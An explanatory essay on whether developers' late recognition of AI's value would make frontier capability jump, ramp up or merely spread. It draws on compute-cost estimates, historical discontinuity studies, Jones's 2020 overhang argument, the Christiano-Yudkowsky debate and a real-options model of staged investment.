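# When AI's value is recognized late: capability jump or steep catch-up

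## Why AI's value might be recognized late, and what is then left unused

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) spend heavily because they expect more capable systems to earn the money back. But for some years developers, investors or governments may underestimate what AI could earn, and so leave money, chips and research ideas unused. Forecasters disagree about what happens once these groups realize their mistake. The disagreement matters for planning because a sudden rise in *frontier capability* would give companies and governments much less warning than a gradual one. Frontier capability is what the most capable AI system in existence can do, whether or not its developer has released it.

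### What a more capable system costs

Developers raise frontier capability mostly by training larger models on more data. This increases *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train a model. Training compute for the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten), according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

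A small example gives a feel for the units. An H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. If 1,000 of them run for two months at 30% of full speed, they get through a little over 10²⁴ FLOP, an illustration that comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. To turn FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

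$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilization, the share of full speed that the chips reach, is 0.3 here. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so the two-month run costs roughly $2 million to $4 million.

Better algorithms also raise capability, because they get more out of the same number of operations. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* attributed about two-thirds of a decade's gains in language models to scale, leaving about a third for everything else. Finding better algorithms also costs money, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind released models took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller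 Chinese developers. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Epoch AI's rough estimate of Anthropic's 2025 spending, based on press reports, is $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Every way of building a more capable system therefore needs funding, and someone has to believe the result will be worth it.

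### The lag, and what it leaves idle

*Recognition lag* is the time between AI becoming worth a large investment and the people with the money acting on it. Google is a well-documented case. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford in December 2025 that the company then "underinvested" and did not scale up its computing (full quotation in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*). Google was also too worried about chatbots making mistakes to release one. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fortune (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, dates Google's change of approach to 2023. The company merged two research units to pool their talent and chips.

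The lag appears to be about six years, but its starting date is uncertain. Nobody in 2017 could have shown that a giant transformer would pay for itself. People choose the date when AI "became worth it" in hindsight, and a skeptic can always argue for a later one.

It is also unclear whether the lag is over. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes an economic model in which the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is fifty times the $500 billion plan for OpenAI's Stargate data centers. Allowing for investors' uncertainty and for benefits that a firm cannot capture lowers the figure to about 15% of world output, still far more than anyone spends. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap, and they accept that investors may see something the model leaves out. The model also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027,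 which they call extremely unlikely, so the $25 trillion figure deserves little weight. It mainly illustrates that the length of the lag depends on what one thinks AI will eventually do.

The *overhang* is capacity (money, chips or known methods) that goes unused during the lag and could raise AI capability soon after someone decides to use it. Other writers use the word differently. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a world that already has enough computers to run many powerful systems by the time someone writes the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* applies it to new algorithms that use existing computers far better than the old ones did. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, found no consensus among researchers and suggested that, if the term must stay, it should refer to how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. The wider definition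 above keeps Stein-Perlman's condition of speed but covers money and methods as well as compute.

Money is the easiest kind of unused resource to see. A company that earns billions and spends a few million on AI has a budget overhang. Much of this overhang is now gone. The five largest cloud and internet companies invested roughly $380 billion in capital in 2025, and Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarizes a paper that puts the figure for 2026 at $755 billion. Such spending now takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the buildout, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

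Chips that are busy with other work can also count as unused. Steve Newman points out in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mainly for video games. Epoch AI estimates that even at the end of 2025, the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and social media recommendation systems, among other uses. Some owners of this computing power might sell or rent it to a frontier developer for the right price.

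Neglected methods are much harder to count. Suppose developers put billions into larger models and only millions into the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Many cheap improvements to that software would then remain undeveloped, and developers could make them quickly by reassigning a modest number of staff. But nobody has a list of these improvements, so any claim about the size of this overhang rests on indirect evidence.

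These unused resources turn into capability at different speeds. A developer that already has the chips can simply reassign them. A developer that has only money must first buy what it needs, and if sellers have little left to sell, a large budget mostly raises prices. Something like this happened in 2026. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI securing more compute.

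### Who has to see it

Several groups have to recognize AI's value separately, and they control different things. The leaders of AI labs decide what to train. Investors and the parent companies of some labs hold most of the money. Chip makers and the firms that build data centers and power plants decide how much capacity will exist a few years from now. Governments issue permits, and could pay for a buildout themselves if they thought it important enough.

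In early 2024, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. According to Epoch AI, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips for AI, also doubted the demand. Wccftech's *TSMC Sees the AI Frenzy Not Stopping Anytime Soon* reports that he dropped his doubts only after meeting the customers and reviewing their finances, and that TSMC then planned capital spending of $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026. By April 2026, the company was working as hard as it could to keep up with demand, according to *TSMC's Q1 Call* (Brown, 2026).

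Such gaps arise partly because a lab's own staff see its systems months before anyone else does, while a chip maker sees orders. The larger reason is probably that a mistake would cost a chip maker more. A lab that overestimates demand for one model has wasted a training run, while a chip maker that overestimates demand owns a factory with no customers, and it has to decide whether to build years before it finds out. Labs also differ from one another. In the discussion under Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), the essayist Gwern argued that OpenAI's rivals could easily afford to copy its approach and lacked only the conviction.

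Even companies convinced of AI's value may spend cautiously, which from the outside looks the same as disbelief. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes in AI's value, but he would rather lose customers for a while than bankrupt the company by overestimating demand, as Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) paraphrases him. Investors seemed to agree. By April 2026 they had responded well to Anthropic's restraint, while demand for shares in the freer-spending OpenAI had weakened, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

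Looking for reasons why firms invest so little, Potlogea and Ho raise the possibility that a firm captures only a small part of the benefit its AI brings. An investment can then be excellent for the world but poor for whoever pays for it. Private investors will not close that gap even if they fully recognize AI's value, but a government might.

### A firm that could pay and does not order

A firm with several billion dollars of yearly profit might have trained its best model in the 1,000-chip run described above. A run 100 times larger would use 100,000 such chips for two months and cost $220 million to $440 million at the same hourly price. The firm could afford it, but its managers would not order it, because they think of the model as a research curiosity and nobody can prove to them what a better one would earn.

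Then they change their minds. They can approve the money in an afternoon, but they still have to obtain:

- **Chips.** Cloud companies ordinarily rent out hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks to months, Epoch AI notes. Labs that want tens of thousands increasingly buy them, which means paying for the whole life of the chip to get two months of training.
- **A building with enough power.** xAI had to build a data center for more than 100,000 H100s before it could train Grok 3.
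- **A network** that lets all those chips work on one model together. Methods that work for a few hundred chips may fail at this size.
- **Data.** By the rule of thumb that Jones used, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold run wants ten times as much.
- **Experiments.** If final runs take 10% to 23% of research compute spending here too, the whole program costs somewhere between $1 billion and $4.5 billion. A latecomer can save some of this by learning from the leaders. How much is unclear: of Denain and Wu's two smaller companies, only MiniMax spent its money in the way this would predict.
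- **People** who have trained models at something like this scale.

The managers may not make the full hundredfold increase at once. Epoch AI expects investors to prefer steps of about tenfold, checking the returns after each, because an overestimate at the top of the range is so expensive. Two such steps would reach the same total, with a wait between them.

If it all works, the firm's new model will have used about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of what Grok 4 used. This would be a large advance for the firm, but it probably would not move the frontier at all.

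Moving the frontier a hundredfold from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $70 billion to $140 billion by the same formula. The run would also need every AI chip in operation at the end of 2025, some 16 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, for about four months. In 2020, Jones could plausibly argue that a hundredfold larger run fitted within the existing budgets of the large technology companies. How far the frontier can move at once therefore depends on how much of the available money and chips frontier training runs already use when AI's value is recognized.

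When funders finally act, frontier capability may *jump*, making gains in a much shorter time that would have taken several years at the earlier trend. It may instead go through a *catch-up ramp*, a period of faster but continuous growth that ends when the unused capacity is used up. Or the new money may mostly produce *spread*, with more developers able to build capable systems and more people using them, but no matching rise in frontier capability.

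## How to tell a jump from a ramp and from spread

AI attracts heavy investment and models improve in all three outcomes, so telling them apart requires measurement. A convenient unit is a year of progress at the earlier rate. If a capability measure has been rising by two points a year and then rises by six in a single year, that year contained three years of earlier progress. The unit works for anything with a reasonably steady trend, such as a chess rating, a benchmark score or training compute.

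A jump is a year in which frontier capability rises by at least three years' worth of earlier progress. The cutoff is arbitrary, but without one people could call any burst of good results a jump. In a catch-up ramp, capability grows faster for several years, but no single year reaches the cutoff. With spread, the frontier advances at its old pace while more developers come within about a year of it and more people use AI. A ramp and spread can happen together, since some of the new money will go to the leaders and some to their rivals.

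These definitions concern what AI systems can do, not their effect on the economy. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), separates the two. Regulation could hold back AI's economic effects for decades after a sudden gain in capability. Or companies might adopt better systems more quickly than they adopted earlier ones, so that the effects arrive faster than the capability did. Davidson also discusses a test from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who calls the transition slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Spread alone could affect the result, because cheaper and more widely used AI raises output even if the best system stays the same.

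Measures that start from zero are no use either. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a new model of scooter. When the first one leaves the factory, the number in the world goes from zero to one, which would have taken infinitely many years at the earlier rate of zero. Revenue from a new kind of AI product would jump in the same way.

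### Jumps in the history of technology

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), Katja Grace and other researchers looked for sudden advances in 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new record, they calculated how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain, then subtracted the years that had passed since the last record. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

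The researchers counted anything above ten years as a discontinuity and anything above 100 years as a large one. They also judged whether each discontinuity was *robust*, meaning it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

The researchers found 88 discontinuities from 63 events. Only ten of those events produced a large, robust discontinuity. These include the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic in 1919 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity, and on average these made up 14% of a trend's total progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

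Neither of the two AI trends had a discontinuity of even ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018, and the most noticeable step, in 2007, was equal to a little over five years of progress. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that helped start the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend was based on just two years of earlier contest results.

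A ten-year threshold is too coarse for AI today. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, ten years of progress means more than three million times as much compute. This is why the cutoff above is lower, and the chess step would count as a jump under it.

Of the ten big events, the atomic bomb is the obvious candidate for one that followed a sudden increase in effort. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. The energy released per kilogram of explosive then rose by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

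But Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, guessed that physics rather than money explains the size of that jump. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, so the first bomb could hardly have been weak. If so, a country that spent a small sum every year would have made the same jump, only later. Gwern objected that weak nuclear devices are possible, since the United States later built one with the force of just ten tons of TNT. Another reader replied that even this device was much closer to other nuclear weapons than to chemical explosives in explosive power per kilogram, the measure that jumped.

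Nuclear weapons may not have brought a jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear progress on this measure, although the evidence is weak. Christiano, in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, also estimates that nuclear weapons cost about as much as conventional explosives for the same power during the war, and probably for several years after it.

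The second transatlantic telegraph cable is a closer match to late recognition. The first cable failed after about a month, the public lost confidence, and Cyrus Field, who led the project, could not raise the capital for another attempt until 1864. A lasting cable followed in 1866. It was a discontinuity of more than 1,300 years in the speed of a short message. The new money clearly brought the date forward, but the gain was so large because a cable is useless unless it reaches the other side of the ocean.

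Effort alone seems to have been enough to produce the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace can tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Ten events are too few to show whether a surge of effort makes a jump more likely, and Grace leaves the role of effort open.

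### The baseline after a period of neglect

Suppose that training compute rises 100-fold in one year. The number of years of earlier progress in that rise is

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

where *g* is the factor by which compute grew in each earlier year. If *g* is 4.5, a little below the pace that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, the answer is about 3 years. Now suppose that developers had been neglecting AI, and compute had grown only 1.3-fold a year. The answer is then about 18 years.

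The chips and the money are the same in both cases. AI Impacts would subtract the year that passed and count only the second case as a discontinuity. A recognition lag lowers the baseline, so the same catch-up looks more like a jump.

Even a short period of neglect can determine whether an analyst finds a discontinuity. Suppose compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, slowed to 1.3-fold a year for two and a half years, and then rose 100-fold in one year. It would end up almost exactly where it would have been without the slowdown. An analyst who extrapolated from the slow years would find a discontinuity of more than 16 years, while one who extrapolated the older trend would find none.

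The rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* do not fully settle which analyst is right. If progress stops for a century and then all the expected progress arrives at once, the researchers do not count a discontinuity. But they also reassess the trend at each new data point, so a few slow years can become part of the baseline. The choice of trend can greatly change the result. Compared with exponential growth in the size of earlier ships, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and compared with that trend it was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

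The recent trend is the better baseline for predicting how surprised people will be, because most of them will have extrapolated it. The older trend is better for judging whether the lag changed where AI ended up. Anyone who claims a jump should probably give both figures. Even a return to the older growth rate would count as a jump when measured against the slower recent trend, since one year of 4.5-fold growth equals almost six years of 1.3-fold growth.

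### From spending to compute to capability

The 100-fold example began with compute, but the first thing to change after recognition is the budget. Davidson connects the two with this equation for the largest training run:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\$} \times \$$$

*Effective compute* is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half as many operations, effective compute doubles.

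If a developer spends 100 times as much on a training run but the rush for chips triples their price, the run is only about 33 times larger. In the extreme case, where the supply of chips is fixed and every buyer's budget rises tenfold, prices also rise tenfold and nobody gets more compute. Davidson expects that demand could push prices up somewhat once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy. He has not estimated by how much, because that depends on how quickly manufacturers can produce more chips. A developer may also spend its new money on serving customers or running experiments, so its largest training run may hardly grow.

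Compute then has to turn into capability. Part of the link comes from *scaling laws*, curves that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the model's error when it predicts text, *C* is training compute, and *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to data, and α is usually small. If α were 0.05, a 100-fold increase in compute would remove about 21% of the error above *E*, and another 100-fold increase would remove about 21% of the remaining error above *E*. A sudden rise in compute should therefore bring a sudden but fairly modest fall in error.

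It is harder to work out what the model can do with its lower error. The historical data give some reason to expect smoother progress in usefulness than in size. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for product features such as ship size. For measures closer to how well a product did its job, the average was 0.3, though there were only six such trends. Training compute is more like ship size, because a determined buyer can increase it a great deal without making the product proportionally more useful.

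Davidson relates compute to usefulness through the *effective FLOP gap*, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means organizations could profitably make the necessary changes to their work within a year. His best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, but he finds anything from one to eight plausible.

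The range is wide because the evidence is thin and conflicting. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be needed, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. Brain size suggests only one or two. In humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, and Davidson extrapolates that a tenfold larger brain would add 120, though he admits the extrapolation is heroic. The gap would exceed five orders of magnitude if a model can learn the first 20% of tasks from examples that take seconds but needs examples that take months to learn the rest. It would be smaller if automating part of a job is so awkward that it doesn't happen until AI is nearly good enough to do the whole job.

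Training runs have also grown since Davidson made these estimates. The largest then used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4's used more than 160 times as much. Davidson doubted that 10²⁷ effective FLOP, measured against 2020 algorithms, would be enough for AI to perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Grok 4's training run passed that amount of compute even if software efficiency has doubled only every two and a half years, as he assumed. But he accepts that the share of tasks AI can perform is hard to measure, so his guess is difficult to check.

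The effect of a sudden rise in compute depends largely on the gap in effective compute between AI that can perform 20% of tasks and AI that can perform all of them. Suppose a developer at the 20% level increases its effective compute 100-fold, or two orders of magnitude. If the gap is two orders of magnitude, its next system can perform every task. If the gap is four, the increase covers half of it, and if the gap is eight, only a quarter. Astral Codex Ten puts the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at two orders of magnitude, and suggests that going from 20% of human jobs to all of them may take a bigger improvement than that.

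Capability might also jump without any jump in compute. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the argument that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, yet human intelligence was a sharp break with the past. This weakly suggests a threshold beyond which a slightly better system becomes far more powerful. If AI has such a threshold, an ordinary increase in compute could take a developer past it and produce a real jump that late recognition did not cause.

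### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose a lab improves its best system steadily but releases nothing for two years. On release day, the public sees two years of progress at once. This is not a jump, because frontier capability includes unreleased systems. It isn't a jump by AI Impacts' method either, because the two years of progress came two years after the last data point. For a government that relies on public releases, though, the effect is much the same as a jump.

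Conversely, a lab might make a sudden advance and release it in stages, so that outsiders see a ramp. Analysts could avoid both mistakes by dating each system from the end of its training, but often only the lab knows that date.

The earlier example of a company that had fallen behind, and whose 100-fold larger training run still fell short of Grok 4's, counts as spread. If such a company overtakes the leader, only the part of its gain above the leader's level counts toward a jump.

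That part may be small, because a follower that is improving faster than the leader usually passes it by a narrow margin and then keeps climbing, which makes the frontier steeper without a visible step. Air travel across the Atlantic was an exception. Planes kept getting faster, but they could not compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record for crossing speed jumped. A new kind of AI system could cause a similar jump if it had to reach a minimum reliability before it could finish a task at all.

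The frontier can also become steeper and stay that way. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until about the time of the first jet-propelled car, and by 164 miles per hour a year afterward. Yet no record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history. Grace found sharp changes of slope in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity, though Grace made this count quickly and thought someone should check it.

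If growth in AI training compute rose from 4.5-fold to 20-fold a year and stayed there, each year would contain two years of progress at the old rate. That is too little to count as a jump in compute by the three-year standard, even though compute would be three years ahead of the old trend after three years. It would not be a catch-up ramp either, because a ramp ends and this faster growth would continue.

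The two curves could look identical for the first few years, so the source of the growth is better evidence than their shape. If developers are training on a rising share of the world's chips, growth has to slow when that share reaches its limit. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and by 0.4 afterward. If the growth comes from faster chip production or faster research, the steeper slope could last much longer.

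## The argument for a jump, and whether recognition comes all at once

The claim that late recognition would make frontier capability jump depends on four premises:

1. Developers could be spending far more on frontier AI than they do.
2. The people who control the money realize this suddenly, and at about the same time.
3. Developers can quickly turn the money into chips, power, data and staff.
4. Capability rises strongly when developers use more of these inputs.

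If any of these fails, the new money either achieves little or takes effect over many years.

Whether a rise in training compute counts as a jump depends as much on its timing as on its size. A 100-fold rise within one year is a jump even if compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year. If the same rise takes two years, at tenfold a year, each year brings only about one and a half years of progress at the earlier rate, which makes it a ramp. But if compute had been growing only 1.3-fold a year, even a tenfold year would bring almost nine years of progress at the earlier rate. Gradual recognition therefore prevents a jump only if the earlier neglect of AI was fairly mild.

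### A hundredfold within months

Andy Jones made the argument in *Are we in an AI overhang?* in July 2020, soon after OpenAI published its language model GPT-3. He considered GPT-3 the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value. He expected that, within months, it would lead companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times larger.

Large technology companies had the money for a much bigger project than GPT-3, which had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and, Jones guessed, another $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, which he rounded to $100 billion for all three. A $1 billion project would take 1% of that. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the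 market. Jones thought executives only had to stop seeing language models as blue-sky research and start asking when they would turn a profit.

Jones also thought compute could become much cheaper. The $5 million estimate assumed Nvidia data-center chips at $10,000 each, or about $1,000 per petaflop-day (10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). In theory, a $1,000 gaming card could do the same work for $25. He doubted that anyone could get close to that figure, because otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner, but he thought at least a tenfold saving was possible.

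He then went through seven things that might get in the way.

| Constraint | Why it might matter | Jones's view |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Researchers expected the trend for GPT models to break down at around 10,000 petaflop-days | Unsure; he suspected he had misunderstood something |
| Length of text | GPT-3 handled 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, and the cost of a simple design grows with the square of the length | Fixable, but perhaps not within months |
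| Data | A model 1,000 times larger would need 10 trillion tokens | Unlikely to matter; the world's books alone contain more |
| Networking | Connecting 500,000 chips is far harder than connecting 500 | Probably solvable, but perhaps not within months |
| Chip supply | GPT-3 needed about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales | Several 100-fold projects could use up the supply |
| Competition | If many companies build similar models, none earns much | Minor while there is so much human work to replace |
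| Running costs | A model 1,000 times larger might cost $2 per page of output | Still very cheap |

These answers weaken Jones's timetable more than his claim that an overhang existed. If GPT-3 needed 1% of a quarter's chip sales, a single project 100 times larger would need a full quarter's sales. Jones accepted that manufacturers could hardly raise production within months, so several companies could not have built such models that quickly. Researchers also expected the scaling trend to break down at only about twice the compute that his figures imply for GPT-3.

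Jones expected a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 to show whether AI could clearly outperform people across a wide range of work. If it could, investors would spend much more, and another 1,000-fold increase was theoretically possible, to about $1 trillion per model. If it could not, progress would slow to the pace at which chips improve.

Nine months after the post, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced a project anywhere near 100 times the compute of GPT-3. Jones agreed that he had been wrong and called his post "shrill". He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months of the post, but thought one 100 times larger was very unlikely by then.

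He explained that he had mistaken his own reaction to GPT-3 for a typical one. He had dropped everything to move into AI safety, and he knew of nobody else who had, even among people already worried about AI. He still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was apparently much harder than he had thought.

The larger models did eventually come. Jones put GPT-3's training compute at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which makes Grok 4's training run, five years after his post, about 1,000 times larger. Training compute therefore grew roughly fourfold a year, with no sign of a hundredfold leap.

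### Can a valuable opportunity go unfunded?

In the discussion under Jones's post, Gwern offered a reason why Google had not already built something like GPT-3. Google Brain, one of the company's two main AI groups, was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea. The other, DeepMind, expected to reproduce the abilities of the human brain piece by piece, and saw no reason to bet on enlarging one simple design. OpenAI had less money and fewer staff, so it had more to gain from a risky bet. All three could see the same published results but had different theories of how AI would advance. According to a later reply, both Google groups had moved a long way toward OpenAI's view by about 2022.

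In September 2021, Paul Christiano debated the general issue with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano expected investors to find valuable opportunities early. If a company can raise $2 billion to train an extraordinarily powerful system, then six months earlier someone could have profited by raising $1 billion to train a weaker one. He therefore expected that by the time AI could transform the world, many companies would have been spending heavily on it for years, and no one would find a cheap way to leap ahead.

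Yudkowsky replied that a slightly weaker system may well exist but may not produce the exciting result that persuades a company's board to put $100 million into a larger version. He gave the Wright brothers' airplane as an example of an advance that came from a thinly funded part of a large field. He added that if investment worked as well as Christiano assumed, companies would have had mRNA vaccine factories ready before Covid-19 arrived.

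Yudkowsky argued that even financial markets react late. He had read about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, several weeks before they shook share prices that September. Christiano pointed out that the market had already drifted down 2.5% in the two weeks before its latest fall of 1.5%, and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

Christiano and Yudkowsky were closer on investment than this suggests. Christiano accepted that new technologies often start in neglected places, but he thought the first versions are usually crude and that others have time to invest while the inventors improve them. He would not be surprised if an industry spent $1 billion a year on a technology that suddenly began earning $1 billion a year, but he did not believe that a $1 billion project would suddenly produce $100 billion a year in revenue. He also said that his view would move toward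 Yudkowsky's if the world went from $100 billion of AI research spending in its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, a scenario very close to the one the second premise describes.

Yudkowsky expected a sudden change mainly because he thought a system could cross a threshold of general intelligence, as human ancestors did. His argument did not depend on investors being slow, and he allowed that a crowded, well-funded industry might lead to such a system.

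### What happened in Go

Both men used the board game Go as a test. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a professional player in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best, in 2016. Yudkowsky saw this as the kind of shock that believers in smooth progress fail to predict. Christiano thought the first AlphaGo was roughly on trend. Go programs had been improving by about one stone (the unit players use for handicaps) a year since 1980. AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play.

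Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, is harder to fit into a smooth trend. Christiano put it about 3,200 rating points above the best system of 2012. That gain took about five years, but would have taken 16 at the earlier rate of about 200 points a year. He first guessed that AlphaGo Zero was five or six years ahead of schedule. After redoing the calculation and allowing for extra hardware and for a test that exaggerates differences between strong programs, he settled on about ten years ahead. That is around three years of progress per year, enough to count as a jump.

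Christiano's explanation was that hardly anyone had invested in Go before. A single programmer had written most of Zen, one of the leading earlier programs. Then a large, well-funded lab took up the problem. Christiano said progress is easier in areas where people have spent little, and that big gains become rarer as more people compete.

Go is therefore a small-scale example of the argument for a jump. One rich organization decided to use plentiful capacity that had been sitting unused, and the best program improved far faster than before. Yudkowsky objected that someone can always find a measure afterward that makes an advance look predictable. Christiano replied that his trend for Go came from 2014, before AlphaGo. Their underlying disagreement is about whether the development of very powerful AI will resemble Go in 2014 or an industry such as chip manufacturing, where rivals have already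 spent fortunes.

By this standard, large language models in 2020 looked much like Go. A $5 million model was at the frontier, and several companies could have paid for one 100 times larger. The comparison no longer works for spending on chips and data centers. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year, and thinks that speeding up compute production now would require dramatic economic changes. But smaller areas within AI could still be neglected, and a well-funded team could make rapid gains in one of them.

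Mathematics turned out to be such an area. Later in 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano gave odds that an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result favors Yudkowsky only slightly, since neither expected it. Christiano had also warned that this field could move quickly because so few people had invested in it.

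### Spending in stages

The argument for a jump requires sudden recognition, meaning that investors commit most of the money before they have seen what a smaller amount would achieve. Epoch AI considers this unlikely. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, xAI's data center, cost nearly $10 billion. A thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion, and an investor who had overestimated the returns would lose most of it. Epoch AI therefore expects the tenfold steps described earlier, with investors checking the revenue from one step before paying for the next. Developers also have a technical reason to scale up gradually, because they want to know how well an algorithm works at one size before they build something far larger.

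Economic theory supports this kind of caution. When an investor can postpone a decision but cannot undo it, being able to wait for more information is valuable. Economists call this ability a *real option*, and it can make even a worthwhile investment worth delaying.

Suppose that a $100 billion AI project will return $300 billion if the technology succeeds and nothing if it fails. The investor thinks the chance of success is 50%. Building everything at once has an expected profit of $50 billion, so it looks like a good idea. But suppose also that a $10 billion pilot would show within a year whether the technology works, and that the delay would reduce the eventual return by 10%, to $270 billion. The investor would then spend the remaining $90 billion only after good news. In billions of dollars, if *p* is the probability of success, the expected profits are

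$$\text{all at once: } 300p - 100 \qquad\qquad \text{pilot first: } 180p - 10$$

At 50%, starting with the pilot is worth $80 billion, compared with $50 billion for building everything immediately. So even an investor who is sure the project is worth more than it costs should start with a tenth of it.

In the same example, spending can jump even when belief changes gradually. Below a 6% chance of success, the investor should do nothing. Between 6% and 75%, the pilot is the best choice, and above 75% it is better to build everything at once. An investor whose confidence rises from 74% to 76% would go from spending $10 billion to $100 billion.

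But thousands of investors will not all cross that line on the same day, because they start with different opinions and costs. Their separate jumps in spending add up to a smoother rise. Total spending would jump only if one piece of news changed many minds at once.

Forecasters and AI researchers have both quickly moved their predictions for advanced AI earlier, forecasters by more. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose users' median date for human-level general AI moved from about 2060 to 2028 in four years. It also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who on average gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, but almost two decades later than the Metaculus date.

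Staging would not necessarily prevent a jump, since a tenfold rise every year would still count as one after a period of severe neglect. But investors would have to see results within a year to keep up that pace, and Epoch AI expects larger projects to take longer to show returns. It also suggests that investors might be able to judge a project before its products reach customers, if benchmarks become good enough to predict what a system will earn.

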